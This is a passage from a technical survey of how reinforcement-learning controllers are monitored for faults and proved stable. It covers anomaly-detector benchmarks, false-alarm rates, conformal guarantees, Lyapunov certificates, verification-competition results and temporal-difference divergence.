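| Model disagreement | 0.720 | 132 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 |
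| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 146 |

Runs without an alarm count as 334 steps. The averages hide large differences between faults. For each fault, the detector with the highest AUROC did as follows:

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Steps before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every reading | Window features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Window features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
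| Readings shuffled in time | Window features | 0.999 | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Stuck engine command | Density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Every movement scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

The last fault, the stuck engine, is hard to detect because it appears only when the controller takes one particular action, and no detector did well on it. PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs. The density score did best, but it rose only after the craft had drifted into unusual states, so it detected the fault's consequences rather than the fault itself.

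Mittag and colleagues applied the first five faults to recordings of normal runs, so the policy never reacted to the bad readings. On a real craft, a delayed or noisy reading would change the policy's next action and then the craft's path. That might make the fault easier to detect, but it would also leave less time to respond.

### Good ranking and late alarms

PEDM had the best AUROC but was the slowest to raise an alarm. AUROC measures only how well a score ranks faulty steps above clean ones, while the timing of an alarm also depends on a threshold. In the benchmark, PEDM's threshold was the highest score in a separate set of clean data, while the threshold for most of the other detectors was a high percentile of clean scores.

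Suppose a lander's prediction error is about 1 in flight and jumps to 10 for a moment at touchdown, when the motion is hard to predict. If the alarm threshold is set at the maximum error seen in clean runs, it will be 10. A fault that raises the error in flight to 3 would then never trigger the alarm, even though 3 is higher than the error at almost every clean step.

PEDM's result for the fault that scaled up every movement matches the severity at which each change in state is 2.2 times its normal size. Even with a fault this large, the alarm took 297 of the 334 steps on average. At the mildest setting, where each change is 1.15 times its normal size, the AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.608.

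A lower threshold would make PEDM raise alarms sooner but also raise more false ones. Other detectors have short delays partly because they raise more false alarms. A detector that flags 2% of steps at random raises its first alarm after 50 steps on average, with or without a fault. When readings were delayed, window features had the shortest detection delay, at 73 steps, but an AUROC of only 0.533, so many of those alarms may have had little to do with the fault.

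### Using more than one step

A detector that relies on prediction error from one step to the next can miss faults that follow a pattern over time. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which causes the same error in reading after reading. Earlier tests did not reveal this weakness because they mostly used noise that was independent at each step or a fixed change such as different gravity.

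Prediction error can miss a fault that changes only how sensor noise is correlated over time. Suppose the noise is normally independent from step to step, with variance v. The difference between two neighbouring readings then contains noise of variance 2v. If a fault makes the noise at each step correlated with the noise two steps earlier, but its variance stays v, the noise in neighbouring readings is still independent. The difference therefore still contains noise of variance 2v, and a model that compares only neighbouring readings cannot detect the fault.

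DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues propose, looks at a window of recent readings instead:

1. For each state variable, it computes 794 features of the window, such as peaks, correlations over time and frequency content.
2. An *isolation forest* scores the features. It splits the data at random and gives a high score to points that end up alone after only a few splits.
3. The average score over all state variables is the anomaly score.

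A version called DEXTER+C adds a cumulative sum on top. DEEDEE, from Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keeps the isolation forests but replaces the 794 features with two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how closely the latest reading x_w resembles the earlier ones,

k = c · exp(−Σ(x_w − xᵢ)²/σ²),

where c and σ are constants. In a test on a simulated robot arm, DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 for DEXTER.

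Aljaafari and colleagues tested the three detectors on standard simulated tasks. Averaging their published AUROC values by type of fault gives:

| Fault | Cases | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-correlated noise in the readings | 12 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Time-correlated noise in the dynamics | 12 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Changed actions, masses or forces | 20 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

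On Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target, PEDM scored 0.50 or 0.51 when sensor noise was correlated over two steps, which fits the calculation above. DEEDEE scored 0.77 to 0.80. PEDM did better on severe changes to the arm's actions or the forces on it, scoring 0.95 to 0.99 compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for DEEDEE.

These tests compared steps before and after the fault within the same run, so drift may have inflated some of the scores. In another arm task, DEXTER scored exactly 0.85 on seven of ten quite different faults, including minor and severe versions of the same fault. Drift is one possible explanation for the identical scores. DEXTER and DEEDEE also score each state variable separately, so they can miss a fault that changes only the relation between two variables.

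*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) followed up the landing benchmark by testing how much different components contribute. It compared 15 detectors on six tasks, with ten policies per task. The paper's own detector, ACTI, predicts each step forwards and backwards in time and compares how well the two predictions fit. It measures how far the result is from its normal value at that point in a run, and averages this distance over the last 20 steps. ACTI's AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER.

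The backward prediction was unnecessary. A version that predicted only forwards, with the same adjustment and averaging, ranked steps about as well and raised alarms sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this version. Averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUROC, compared with 0.009 for the adjustment to the time step and 0.010 for including the action.

Actions may matter more than the small gain from including them suggests. The main comparison kept only the four faults whose severity could be set reliably in all six tasks: noise, lost readings, a sudden shift and a stuck actuator. Three of these corrupt the readings directly. The comparison excluded the two hardest faults in the landing benchmark, delayed readings and the fault tied to one action. The adjustment to the time step also assumes that runs follow a similar schedule, which is true of landings but not of a plant that runs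 continuously.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. In the landing benchmark, Mittag and colleagues also set each detector's threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps and measured the share of clean steps it flagged. PEDM had the lowest share, an average of 37.8% of clean steps over the nine faults.

Suppose that one step in 1,000 is faulty. In a million steps:

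- 1,000 steps are faulty, and the detector flags 950 of them.
- 999,000 steps are clean, and the detector flags 0.378 × 999,000 ≈ 377,600 of them.
- The share of true alarms is 950/(950 + 377,600) ≈ 0.25%, or one in 400.

For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of clean steps. ACTI flags 12.8% of clean steps on average, and at that rate about 0.7% of alarms would be true.

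This calculation is only an illustration and does not predict how PEDM would perform. The 37.8% is an average over easy and hard faults, each with its own threshold, and the benchmark's actual alarm threshold for PEDM was much higher. The rate of one faulty step in 1,000 is invented.

It also treats every flagged step as a separate alarm, but a real fault usually lasts for many steps. Suppose the monitor divides time into blocks of 20 steps and raises an alarm only if it flags at least 17 of them. If flags are independent, the monitor raises an alarm in 98.4% of faulty blocks but only 0.002% of clean ones. With one block in 1,000 faulty, about 98% of alarms would be true.

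However, flags in a closed loop are not independent. If a gust puts an aircraft in an unusual but harmless attitude, the monitor may flag every step until the aircraft levels out. In the extreme case where all 20 steps in a block get the same result, the share of alarms that are true stays at 0.25%. The benefit of pooling therefore depends on how long false flags last, which a developer can measure on clean runs. Pooling also delays alarms, since this rule needs at least 17 steps to respond to a new fault.

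### What a guarantee covers

*Conformal prediction* can put a proven limit on false alarms without assuming a bell curve:

1. Run the controller for 99 clean episodes and record the highest score in each.
2. Set the threshold at the 95th of these values, counting up from the lowest.
3. In operation, raise an alarm if the score passes the threshold.

If the next clean episode is like the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. At most five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm in that episode is at most 5%. To limit false alarms to one episode in 1,000, the developer needs at least 999 clean episodes.

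The proof requires the episodes to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Steps within an episode usually aren't exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. The recipe therefore uses one value per episode. A new policy, a worn motor or a change of season can also break the assumption. The guarantee covers only false alarms. The monitor was calibrated on episodes without faults, so there is no guaranteed minimum for how many faults it will catch.

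Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim a guarantee on the share of anomalous steps that their detector catches. Five networks learn to reconstruct each next state from a compressed code and the current state, and they reconstruct rare transitions poorly. The detector sets a threshold low in the range of reconstruction errors from normal operation. With the parameter δ at 0.05, only 5% of those errors fall below the threshold. The detector flags a step if all five networks' errors reach it.

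For a single network, the claimed detection rate of 95% follows if anomalous steps produce errors at least as large as normal steps do. But 95% of normal steps also reach the threshold, and a monitor that raised an alarm at random 95% of the time would meet the same guarantee. If five networks must all agree, the detector flags between 75% and 95% of normal steps. The guaranteed detection rate falls to 75%, because each network has a 5% chance of missing the anomaly and these chances can add up to 25%.

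Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use several networks to reduce the false positives. The assumption about errors also may not hold, because a frozen sensor repeats its last reading, which may be easier to reconstruct than a changing one.

Their detector may still be useful, because its ability to rank steps doesn't depend on the guarantee. In four simulated tasks, its overall AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.88, higher than four earlier detectors achieved, though some of those did better on particular faults. In three of the four tasks, for example, DEXTER was better at detecting random changes to the actions.

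### Predicting failure instead of unfamiliarity

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar behaviour would raise some needless alarms. If the actuator in the one-number system delivered 60% of each push instead of 40%, the state would change at the rate x − 1.2x = −0.2x. It would still return to 0, but more slowly than usual. A dynamics model would correctly detect a fault, although the policy could still handle it.

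A failure predictor learns from labelled runs which situations lead to failure. The risk scores of Uesato and colleagues and of He and colleagues predicted failure mainly from the starting conditions. *SAFE* (2025) updates its prediction throughout the run, for vision-language-action models like those that He and colleagues retrained. These models often receive instructions for tasks they were not trained on. They succeed at 80–90% of familiar tasks and 30–60% of new ones, so a monitor that treated every new task as a failure would stop many runs that would have succeeded.

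SAFE reads the model's internal features eₜ, the activations in its last layer, at each step. A small network g turns them into a number, a sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the score adds up the results so far:

zₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

Training raises the score in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones. It needs to know only whether each run failed, not when it went wrong. The approach is based on the observation that the features of one of the models moved into the same region when it was failing, even on different tasks. In one run, they entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

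The tests covered four combinations of model and simulated benchmark, with some tasks held back from the monitor's training. The average AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones was:

| Score | Tasks used to train the monitor | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Distance to nearest stored examples | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The three scores were almost equally good on the training tasks and differed mainly on new ones. The gap was largest on the SimplerEnv benchmark, where the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.88 to 0.53, close to chance, and SAFE fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. However, on new tasks in two of the four combinations, methods that checked whether the model's proposed actions were consistent did slightly better than either version of SAFE.

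SAFE uses conformal prediction to calibrate a separate threshold for each time step on successful runs. If a new successful run is exchangeable with these calibration runs, the chance that it triggers a false alarm at any point is at most a chosen α. But the calibration runs come from the training tasks, so this guarantee doesn't cover the new tasks SAFE is meant for.

The probability that an alarm is true depends on how often runs fail, so it is not simply 1 − α. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of successful runs (α = 5%) and catches 80% of failures. About 64% of its alarms are true if one run in ten fails, but fewer than 2% are true if one run in 1,000 fails.

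Failure predictors also need failed runs to learn from. A model that fails at half of its new tasks provides plenty, but the simulated humanoid fell only once in 110,000 episodes, so its predictor would again depend on failures from earlier versions of the policy or failures found by a search.

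## Can the stability of a trained controller be proved?

Engineers can prove that a trained controller is stable if the system is small and they have equations for it. Such a proof covers every starting state in a region, which no finite number of test episodes can do. It usually relies on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity.

### The conditions and a worked certificate

Suppose the state x changes at the rate x′ = f(x), where f includes the policy's actions, and the target is x = 0. A smooth function V is a Lyapunov function on a region around the target if

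- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region
- V′(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 at every state in the region except 0.

Here ∇V is the slope of V in each direction, so V′ is the rate at which V changes along the path through x. Calculating V′ at x requires the value of f only at x, so it doesn't require solving for the path.

In the one-number system x′ = x + u, with the policy −2x clipped at 0.6, V = x² works. Its rate of change is V′ = 2x · x′, and for positive x:

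- Up to 0.3, V′ = 2x · (−x) = −2x², which is negative.
- Between 0.3 and 0.6, V′ = 2x(x − 0.6), which is also negative.
- At 0.6, V′ is zero, and above 0.6 it is positive.

V therefore falls from every state smaller than 0.6 in size, which is exactly the region of attraction found earlier by solving the equation.

With more than one state variable, a path can leave a region where V falls everywhere, even while V is still falling. The proof therefore needs a bounded *sublevel set*, the set of states where V is at most some number c, that lies entirely inside the region. A path that starts in this set can't leave, because V would have to rise. Suppose V = a² + 100b² falls everywhere in the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1. The sublevel sets that fit inside have c below 1, and the largest are close to an ellipse 2 wide and 0.2 high, which covers about 8% of the square. Paths from the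 other 92% of states may well return to the target, but this V doesn't prove that they do.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, note that most neural methods first find a region where the conditions hold and then fit a sublevel set inside it, which often leaves a much smaller region than necessary. Their method instead trains V to enlarge the sublevel set directly. It takes a grid of sample states and counts a sample only if V falls there and at every other sample where V is no higher. For example, if five samples are ordered by increasing V and V falls at all but the fourth, only the first three count. Training adjusts V to raise this count.

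They also choose a form of V that is positive automatically,

V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx,

where φ is a small neural network and P is a matrix for which xᵀPx is positive at every state except 0. Training then has to satisfy only the condition that V falls.

### Which rewards lead to a stable policy?

In the first section, a steep discount made an unstable policy the cheapest. The same happens in a system that moves in steps, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with a cost of x² + 100u² per step and a discount factor of 0.2. Under the policy u = −kx, each step multiplies the state by 2 − k, so the loop is stable only if k is between 1 and 3. As long as the sum converges, the total discounted cost from x₀ is

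x₀²(1 + 100k²) / (1 − 0.2(2 − k)²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 40k² + 20.2k − 0.4 = 0, so k ≈ 0.019.

| Gain k | State multiplied by | Cost from x₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5.00 |
| 0.019 (optimal) | 1.98 | 4.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 126 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 238 |

Under the optimal policy, the state grows about 930-fold in ten steps. The cost stays finite because, at each step, the squared state grows 3.9-fold while the discount divides its weight by five. Every stabilising gain has a cost at least 26 times that of the optimal gain.

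The long-run cost V of a policy shows when discounting causes this problem. If the immediate cost is ℓ and the next state is x⁺, then V(x) = ℓ + γV(x⁺), which rearranges to

V(x⁺) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ] / γ.

The long-run cost V falls only where the immediate cost ℓ is greater than (1 − γ)V. In the example, ℓ is 1.04x² and (1 − γ)V is 3.85x², so V rises. Without a discount, γ is 1 and V falls wherever ℓ is positive. If V is also finite, it is a Lyapunov function.

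Let r be the weight on u², which was 100 above. For this system, the optimal k reaches 1 when γ = r/(1 + 2r), or 0.4975 for r = 100. A discount factor of 0.5 or more therefore gives a stable policy for any r. At a discount factor of 0.2, the optimal policy is stable only if r is below 1/3. Stability also requires the cost to depend on the state. If the cost depends only on u, applying no control has zero cost and is optimal at every discount factor.

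A more general test covers nonlinear systems. If the long-run cost is never more than C times the immediate cost, V falls for any γ above 1 − 1/C. In the example, the best undiscounted cost is about 301x² and the immediate cost is at least x², so C = 301 and the test requires γ above 0.997. This is much stricter than necessary, since 0.5 is enough, and a common choice such as 0.99 would fail the test even though its optimal policy is stable.

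These results are about exact optima. A trained network only approximates one, so its stability needs a separate proof even when the reward is suitable.

### Learning a certificate from counterexamples

For most nonlinear systems nobody can guess V, so a network learns it. Checking V at sample states is not a proof, because it could fail between them. Many methods therefore alternate between learning and checking, a procedure called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

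1. Train a candidate V on sample states.
2. Let a verifier search the whole region for a state that violates the conditions.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and return to step 1.
4. If it proves that there are none, V is a certificate.

A small example can be worked by hand. A mass slides without friction at position p and speed v, and the policy pushes it with force −p − v, so p′ = v and v′ = −p − v. Let the candidate be V = p² + v² + b·pv, where the single number b stands in for the parameters of a network. V is positive away from the target if b is between −2 and 2, and

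V′ = −2v² + b(v² − pv − p²).

- The learner starts with b = 0. The verifier returns the state (1, 0), where V′ is zero.
- At that state V′ = −b, so b must be positive. The learner tries 1.9, and the verifier returns (1, −2), where V′ = 1.5.
- At the second state V′ = −8 + 5b, so b must be below 1.6. The learner tries 1, which gives V′ = −(p² + pv + v²). This is negative everywhere except at the target, and the loop ends.

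The mass returns to the target from both (1, 0) and (1, −2), so these violating states are not failure states. They show only that those versions of V were wrong. The loop may also never end, which could mean that the policy is unstable, that the network for V is too small, or that the verifier ran out of time. In some methods the learner adjusts the policy as well as V, which makes a proof easier to find but changes the controller.

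### Three kinds of verifier

A *satisfiability solver* such as dReal, which Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use, searches the region for a state where V′ is zero or positive. It calculates the range of values V′ could take over a box of states, discards the box if no violation is possible, and otherwise splits it into smaller boxes. It can handle smooth functions such as sine and tanh, which is common in networks. It either proves that no violation exists or returns a small box where the condition fails or comes within a chosen tolerance of failing.

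*Semidefinite programming* works on polynomials. It tries to write −V′ as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. For the sliding mass with b = 1,

−V′ = p² + pv + v² = (v + p/2)² + ¾p²,

and anyone can check this proof by multiplying it out. The computation is an optimisation over a matrix whose size grows quickly with the number of state variables. For polynomials of degree 8, the matrix has 15 rows with two variables, 210 with six and 1,820 with twelve. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos also mention that these methods are sensitive to numerical error. A neural network is not a polynomial, so the engineer has to replace it with polynomial bounds or constraints.

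*Bound propagation with branching* carries upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. The one-number system can show how it works. For positive x, the clipped policy gives

x′ = −x + 2·ReLU(x − 0.3),

where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the verifier has to prove that x′ is negative for x between 0.1 and 0.5. Bounding the two terms separately gives at most −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, which proves nothing. Cutting the range at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45 makes four pieces, and the same method then gives a negative bound on each.

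Bounding the ReLU from above with a straight line works better. Between 0.1 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.3) is never more than 0.5(x − 0.1), so x′ is at most −x + (x − 0.1) = −0.1. This proves the claim without any cuts, because the linear bound accounts for how the two terms vary together.

The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which came first in the competition reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It tunes its bounding lines by gradient ascent. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into pieces and uses the split to tighten them. It runs on graphics processors, which can bound many pieces at once.

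All three methods become harder as state variables are added. A cruder method, checking V′ at points on a grid, shows how fast the work can grow. If V′ changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, measured as the largest difference in any one variable, and is below −0.1 at a grid point, it is negative everywhere within 0.025 of that point. Covering a range of width 1 then takes 20 grid points for one state variable and 20⁶, or 64 million, for six.

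### Why the area around the target needs separate treatment

V and V′ approach zero at the target, so a small numerical error there can change the sign of V′. In the one-number system, V′ = −2x² near the target, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.0001 can't distinguish V′ from zero within about 0.007 of the target. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos point out that earlier neural methods therefore proved stability only outside a small neighbourhood of the target.

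The violation may also be real, because a trained network rarely outputs exactly the right action at the target. If the policy were u = −2x + 0.001, the state would settle at 0.001 instead of 0, and V = x² would rise as the state moved from 0 toward 0.001. An engineer can correct a known offset by subtracting it from the policy's output.

Close to the target, calculus can replace the solver. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos split the motion into a linear part and a remainder, f(x) = Ax + g(x), and use bounds on the derivatives of f to limit g. They then construct the matrix P in their Lyapunov function so that V must fall near the target. With one state variable, let x′ = −x + g(x), where the size of g is at most Cx². Then

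V′ = 2x · x′ ≤ −2x² + 2C|x|³,

which is negative for every nonzero state smaller than 1/C. The solver has to check only the states further out. This argument needs f to be twice differentiable. A ReLU network has kinks where it isn't, though the argument is even simpler if the target lies inside one of the network's linear pieces.

Without this step, the proof covers only the ring where c₁ < V < c₂. If the system moves continuously, a path that starts in the ring will reach the inner set, where V is at most c₁, and stay there, though it may never reach the target. If the controller acts in discrete time steps, the engineer must also prove that the system can't jump from the inner set past the ring in one step.

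### What the verification competitions have shown

In the yearly VNN-COMP competition, organisers run each team's verification tool on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. One set of 80 problems concerns the Lyapunov stability of a neural network controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. For each problem, the tool must prove that a property holds throughout a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V < c₂, or find a state that violates it. The complete network has only 275 parameters, and the time limit averages about 27 seconds per problem.

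Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list results for only one tool on this set. α,β-CROWN proved 68 properties and refuted 12. In July 2026, five tools appeared in the results:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 0 |
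| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 8 |

NNV and PyRAT found most of the violations but did not prove any properties. They could refute a property by finding one state that violates it, but proving one requires covering every state. Agate's wrong answers probably came from a bug that spoiled the counterexamples it reported.

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard its properties are to prove. Five tools proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters in one or both years, but those properties usually concern small changes to one image. A stability property covers a wide range of states, and its network combines the controller, the Lyapunov function and the model of the quadrotor. Proofs about a controller's network alone are also easier. In 2026, three tools proved or disproved all 186 properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. These properties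 relate a network's inputs to the turn it advises, but don't show what happens to the aircraft after a series of turns.

A second set in the competition checks *safety certificates* for control tasks with two to six state variables. A valid certificate guarantees that the system stays within a safe set, but not that it returns to its target. Under u = −x, for example, the one-number system stays wherever it starts, so it never leaves a safe set but also never reaches its target of 0. In 2025 only α,β-CROWN decided all 12 problems correctly, and in 2026 Vibecheck and NeuralSAT did too. Six of the 12 certificates were valid. Each task comes with one pre-trained certificate and one that was trained further, so the six valid ones may be those that were trained further.

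Together, the 68 stability results don't prove stability for the whole quadrotor, because the rings were chosen at random and may not cover the region of attraction. A quadrotor flying in three dimensions also has twelve state variables, even in the simplest model.

The proofs also depend on the software being correct. Across the competition's main track in 2026, the organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. They counted none from Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using the coding assistant Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

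Rounding causes further trouble because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a real controller rounds its numbers. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that relies on a tolerance of 0.0001 in the output no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. An engineer can allow for rounding by requiring V to fall by more than the largest possible rounding error, but this is impossible at the target itself.

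### Proving stability after ordinary training

The α,β-CROWN team used the verifier's branching while training the quadrotor's controller and its Lyapunov function. The results therefore show that tools can verify a controller built for verification. A policy from ordinary reinforcement learning comes without a Lyapunov function, and a simple one may not exist for it.

The critic is a natural candidate because it estimates the policy's long-run cost. By the rearranged cost equation, the exact long-run cost V falls wherever the immediate cost is more than (1 − γ)V. At a discount factor of 0.99, it falls wherever it is less than 100 times the immediate cost.

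Even when the exact cost satisfies this, the critic may be too inaccurate to use. Suppose each step costs 1 until the system reaches its target. The long-run cost of a state T steps away is then (1 − 0.99ᵀ)/0.01, which is 99.9 for a state about 690 steps away and 100 for a state from which the system never reaches the target. A critic with an error of 0.1 could assign both states the same cost, although the first is in the region of attraction and the second is a failure state. A second network can learn a correction to the critic through the same loop of counterexamples.

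Another option is a *generalised Lyapunov function*, where V may rise for a few steps as long as it falls over several. The first section described a policy that turns the state (a, b) into (2b, 0) and so reaches (0, 0) in two steps. With V = a² + b², the values starting from (0, 1) are 1, 4 and 0. V fails the ordinary test because it rises at the first step, but it passes the generalised test because it is lower after two steps than at the start.

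A function that falls over M steps also provides an ordinary Lyapunov function. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the states after x, and define

W(x) = V(x) + V(x₁) + … + V(x_{M−1}).

After one step, W changes by V(x_M) − V(x), which is negative. In the example, W = a² + b² + (2b)² = a² + 5b². One step changes this to 4b², so W falls by a² + b². The engineer can therefore start from a simple V and construct W by summing V along the system's trajectory.

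The condition can also use a weighted average of later values. With two steps and nonnegative weights that add up to 1, it requires

w₁V(x₁) + w₂V(x₂) < V(x).

The corresponding ordinary function is W = V(x) + w₂V(x₁). With more weight on the second step, V can rise further at the first.

This flexibility makes verification harder. To check M steps, the verifier has to pass its bounds through M copies of the policy and the model, and the bounds become looser with each copy. It also has to confirm that the intermediate states stay inside the region where the model is valid.

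### Certificates that hold with a probability

When a complete proof would take too much computation, an engineer can test random states and make a statistical claim instead. If V falls at all of 10,000 states drawn at random from a region, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the states where V doesn't fall make up less than 0.03% of the region.

That does not mean that the system returns from 99.97% of the region. Suppose a system's state is a single number x, which starts anywhere between 0 and 0.5 and decreases everywhere except between 0.3 and 0.3001, where it increases slightly. This strip is only 0.02% of the range, and a test of 10,000 random states would miss it 14% of the time. But the strip stops every path that starts above it, so the system fails to reach 0 from about 40% of the starting states.

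Testing whole paths avoids this problem, because the 3/n rule then limits the share of starting states that fail. But a simulation has to stop, so it can't show that the state would stay near the target forever. The engineer can instead prove stability for a small region around the target and count a simulated path as a success once it enters that region. The probability then applies only to reaching the region, and a small region takes less computation to verify than a large one.

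Such a claim still allows for failure states, and it holds only for the mix of starts in the test.

The competition's results suggest that treating statistical evidence as proof is risky. NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction, which scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. In 2025, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties of image classifiers as proved, possibly using that method. Under the scoring that allowed for small rounding errors, 19 of those results were wrong.

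### What a proof leaves out

A stability proof applies to one frozen policy, a model of the system, a region of states and an assumption about what the controller can measure. The one-number system shows what happens when these don't match reality. Its certificate promises a return to 0 from every state smaller than 0.6. In the table below, the other rows give the results that hold in the worst case:

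| Difference from the model | Starts covered | Where the state ends up |
|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.6 | at 0 |
| Actuator delivers only 80% of each push | below 0.48 | at 0 |
| Outside push of up to 0.1 | below 0.5 | within 0.1 of 0 |
| Sensor wrong by up to 0.05 | below 0.6 | within 0.1 of 0 |
| All three | below 0.38 | within 0.3 of 0 |

With the weak actuator, the state diverges when it starts at 0.55. The original proof covered that starting state, but it was correct only for a system whose actuator worked.

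A *robust certificate* allows for such differences by requiring V to fall under the worst combination of them. V = x² still works here, but the guarantee is weaker. With all three differences at once, the maximum inward push is 0.48 and the outside push cancels 0.1 of it, so the state can run away once it reaches 0.38. Closer to zero, the sensor error weakens the response further, and the worst-case rate is −0.6x + 0.18, which is negative only above 0.3. The certificate therefore guarantees almost nothing, because it covers only starts up to 0.38 and shows only that they get to within 0.3 of zero.

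If the equations are unknown, engineers can learn a model from data. For example, a small network approximates the equations of motion of the competition's quadrotor, and the proofs apply to that network. They also hold for the original equations only if V falls by enough to outweigh the approximation error. An error of up to 0.1 in the rate of change has the same effect as an outside push of up to 0.1. The engineer needs a limit on this error throughout the certified region, which a low average error on test data does not provide. If the system's behaviour changes gradually from state to state, enough measurements can give such a limit, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. A real quadrotor will also differ from the original equations.

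Many controllers can't measure the whole state. A robot may have a sensor for position but not for speed, so it has to estimate the speed from earlier readings. This is called *output feedback*, and the proof must cover errors in the estimate as well as the state itself. An estimator for all six of the planar quadrotor's state variables would add six errors, making twelve variables in total. On the grid described earlier, that would raise the number of points from 64 million to about 4 × 10¹⁵. Better verifiers avoid checking a full grid, but they still have to search the larger space.

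Controllers that use cameras are even harder to verify, because no simple equation relates the state of the system to the image. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A second network replaces the camera by generating an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing other changes in the scene. The verifier can then treat the two networks as one with four inputs. The problems required the steering commands to stay close to a simpler approximation, and nine tools decided all 60 of them. These results cover only the images that the second network can generate, so they may not hold for glare, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar runway.

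A certificate can also help detect when its assumptions fail. If accurate measurements of the state show V rising inside the certified region, at least one assumption behind the proof is wrong. With the actuator at 80%, V rises once the state is above 0.48, before it reaches the edge of the original region at 0.6. At that point, a controller with a separate, working actuator that can apply the full force of 1 could still bring the system back.

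## Why can reinforcement learning fail to converge?

A stability proof requires a finished policy, which training doesn't always produce. The learner's estimates can grow without limit, and a policy that has improved for millions of steps can lose nearly all of that improvement.

### Correcting one estimate towards another

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the *value* of each state, the discounted sum of rewards that the policy will collect from there. The learner could wait until the end of each episode and add up the actual rewards. But that is slow, the sums vary widely, and a plant that runs continuously has no end to wait for. *Temporal-difference learning* corrects the estimate after every step instead. When the policy moves from state s to state s′ and earns a reward r, the learner applies

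v(s) ← v(s) + α[r + γv(s′) − v(s)],

where α is the step size and γ the discount factor. The sum r + γv(s′) is the *target*, and the bracket is the temporal-difference error. If v(s) = 10, v(s′) = 12, r = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 11.8, the error is 1.8, and v(s) rises to 10.18. Part of the target is itself an estimate, and correcting one estimate towards another is called *bootstrapping*.

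This version keeps a separate number for every state. A robot's joint angles and speeds can take far too many values for that, so the learner uses a function with adjustable parameters w:

w ← w + α[r + γv(s′) − v(s)]∇v(s).

Here ∇v(s) measures how strongly each parameter affects v(s). Changing w to correct the value of one state also changes the values of others, possibly including s′, whose value was part of the target.

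### The smallest example of divergence

Two states share a single parameter. The first has the estimated value w and the second 2w. The first always leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so both true values are 0 and w = 0 is exactly right. The learner updates only the step from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the error is 0 + 0.9 · 2w − w = 0.8w, and the update is

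w ← w + 0.1 · 0.8w = 1.08w.

| Updates | w (value of the first state) | Target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.94 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 3.89 | 1.73 |
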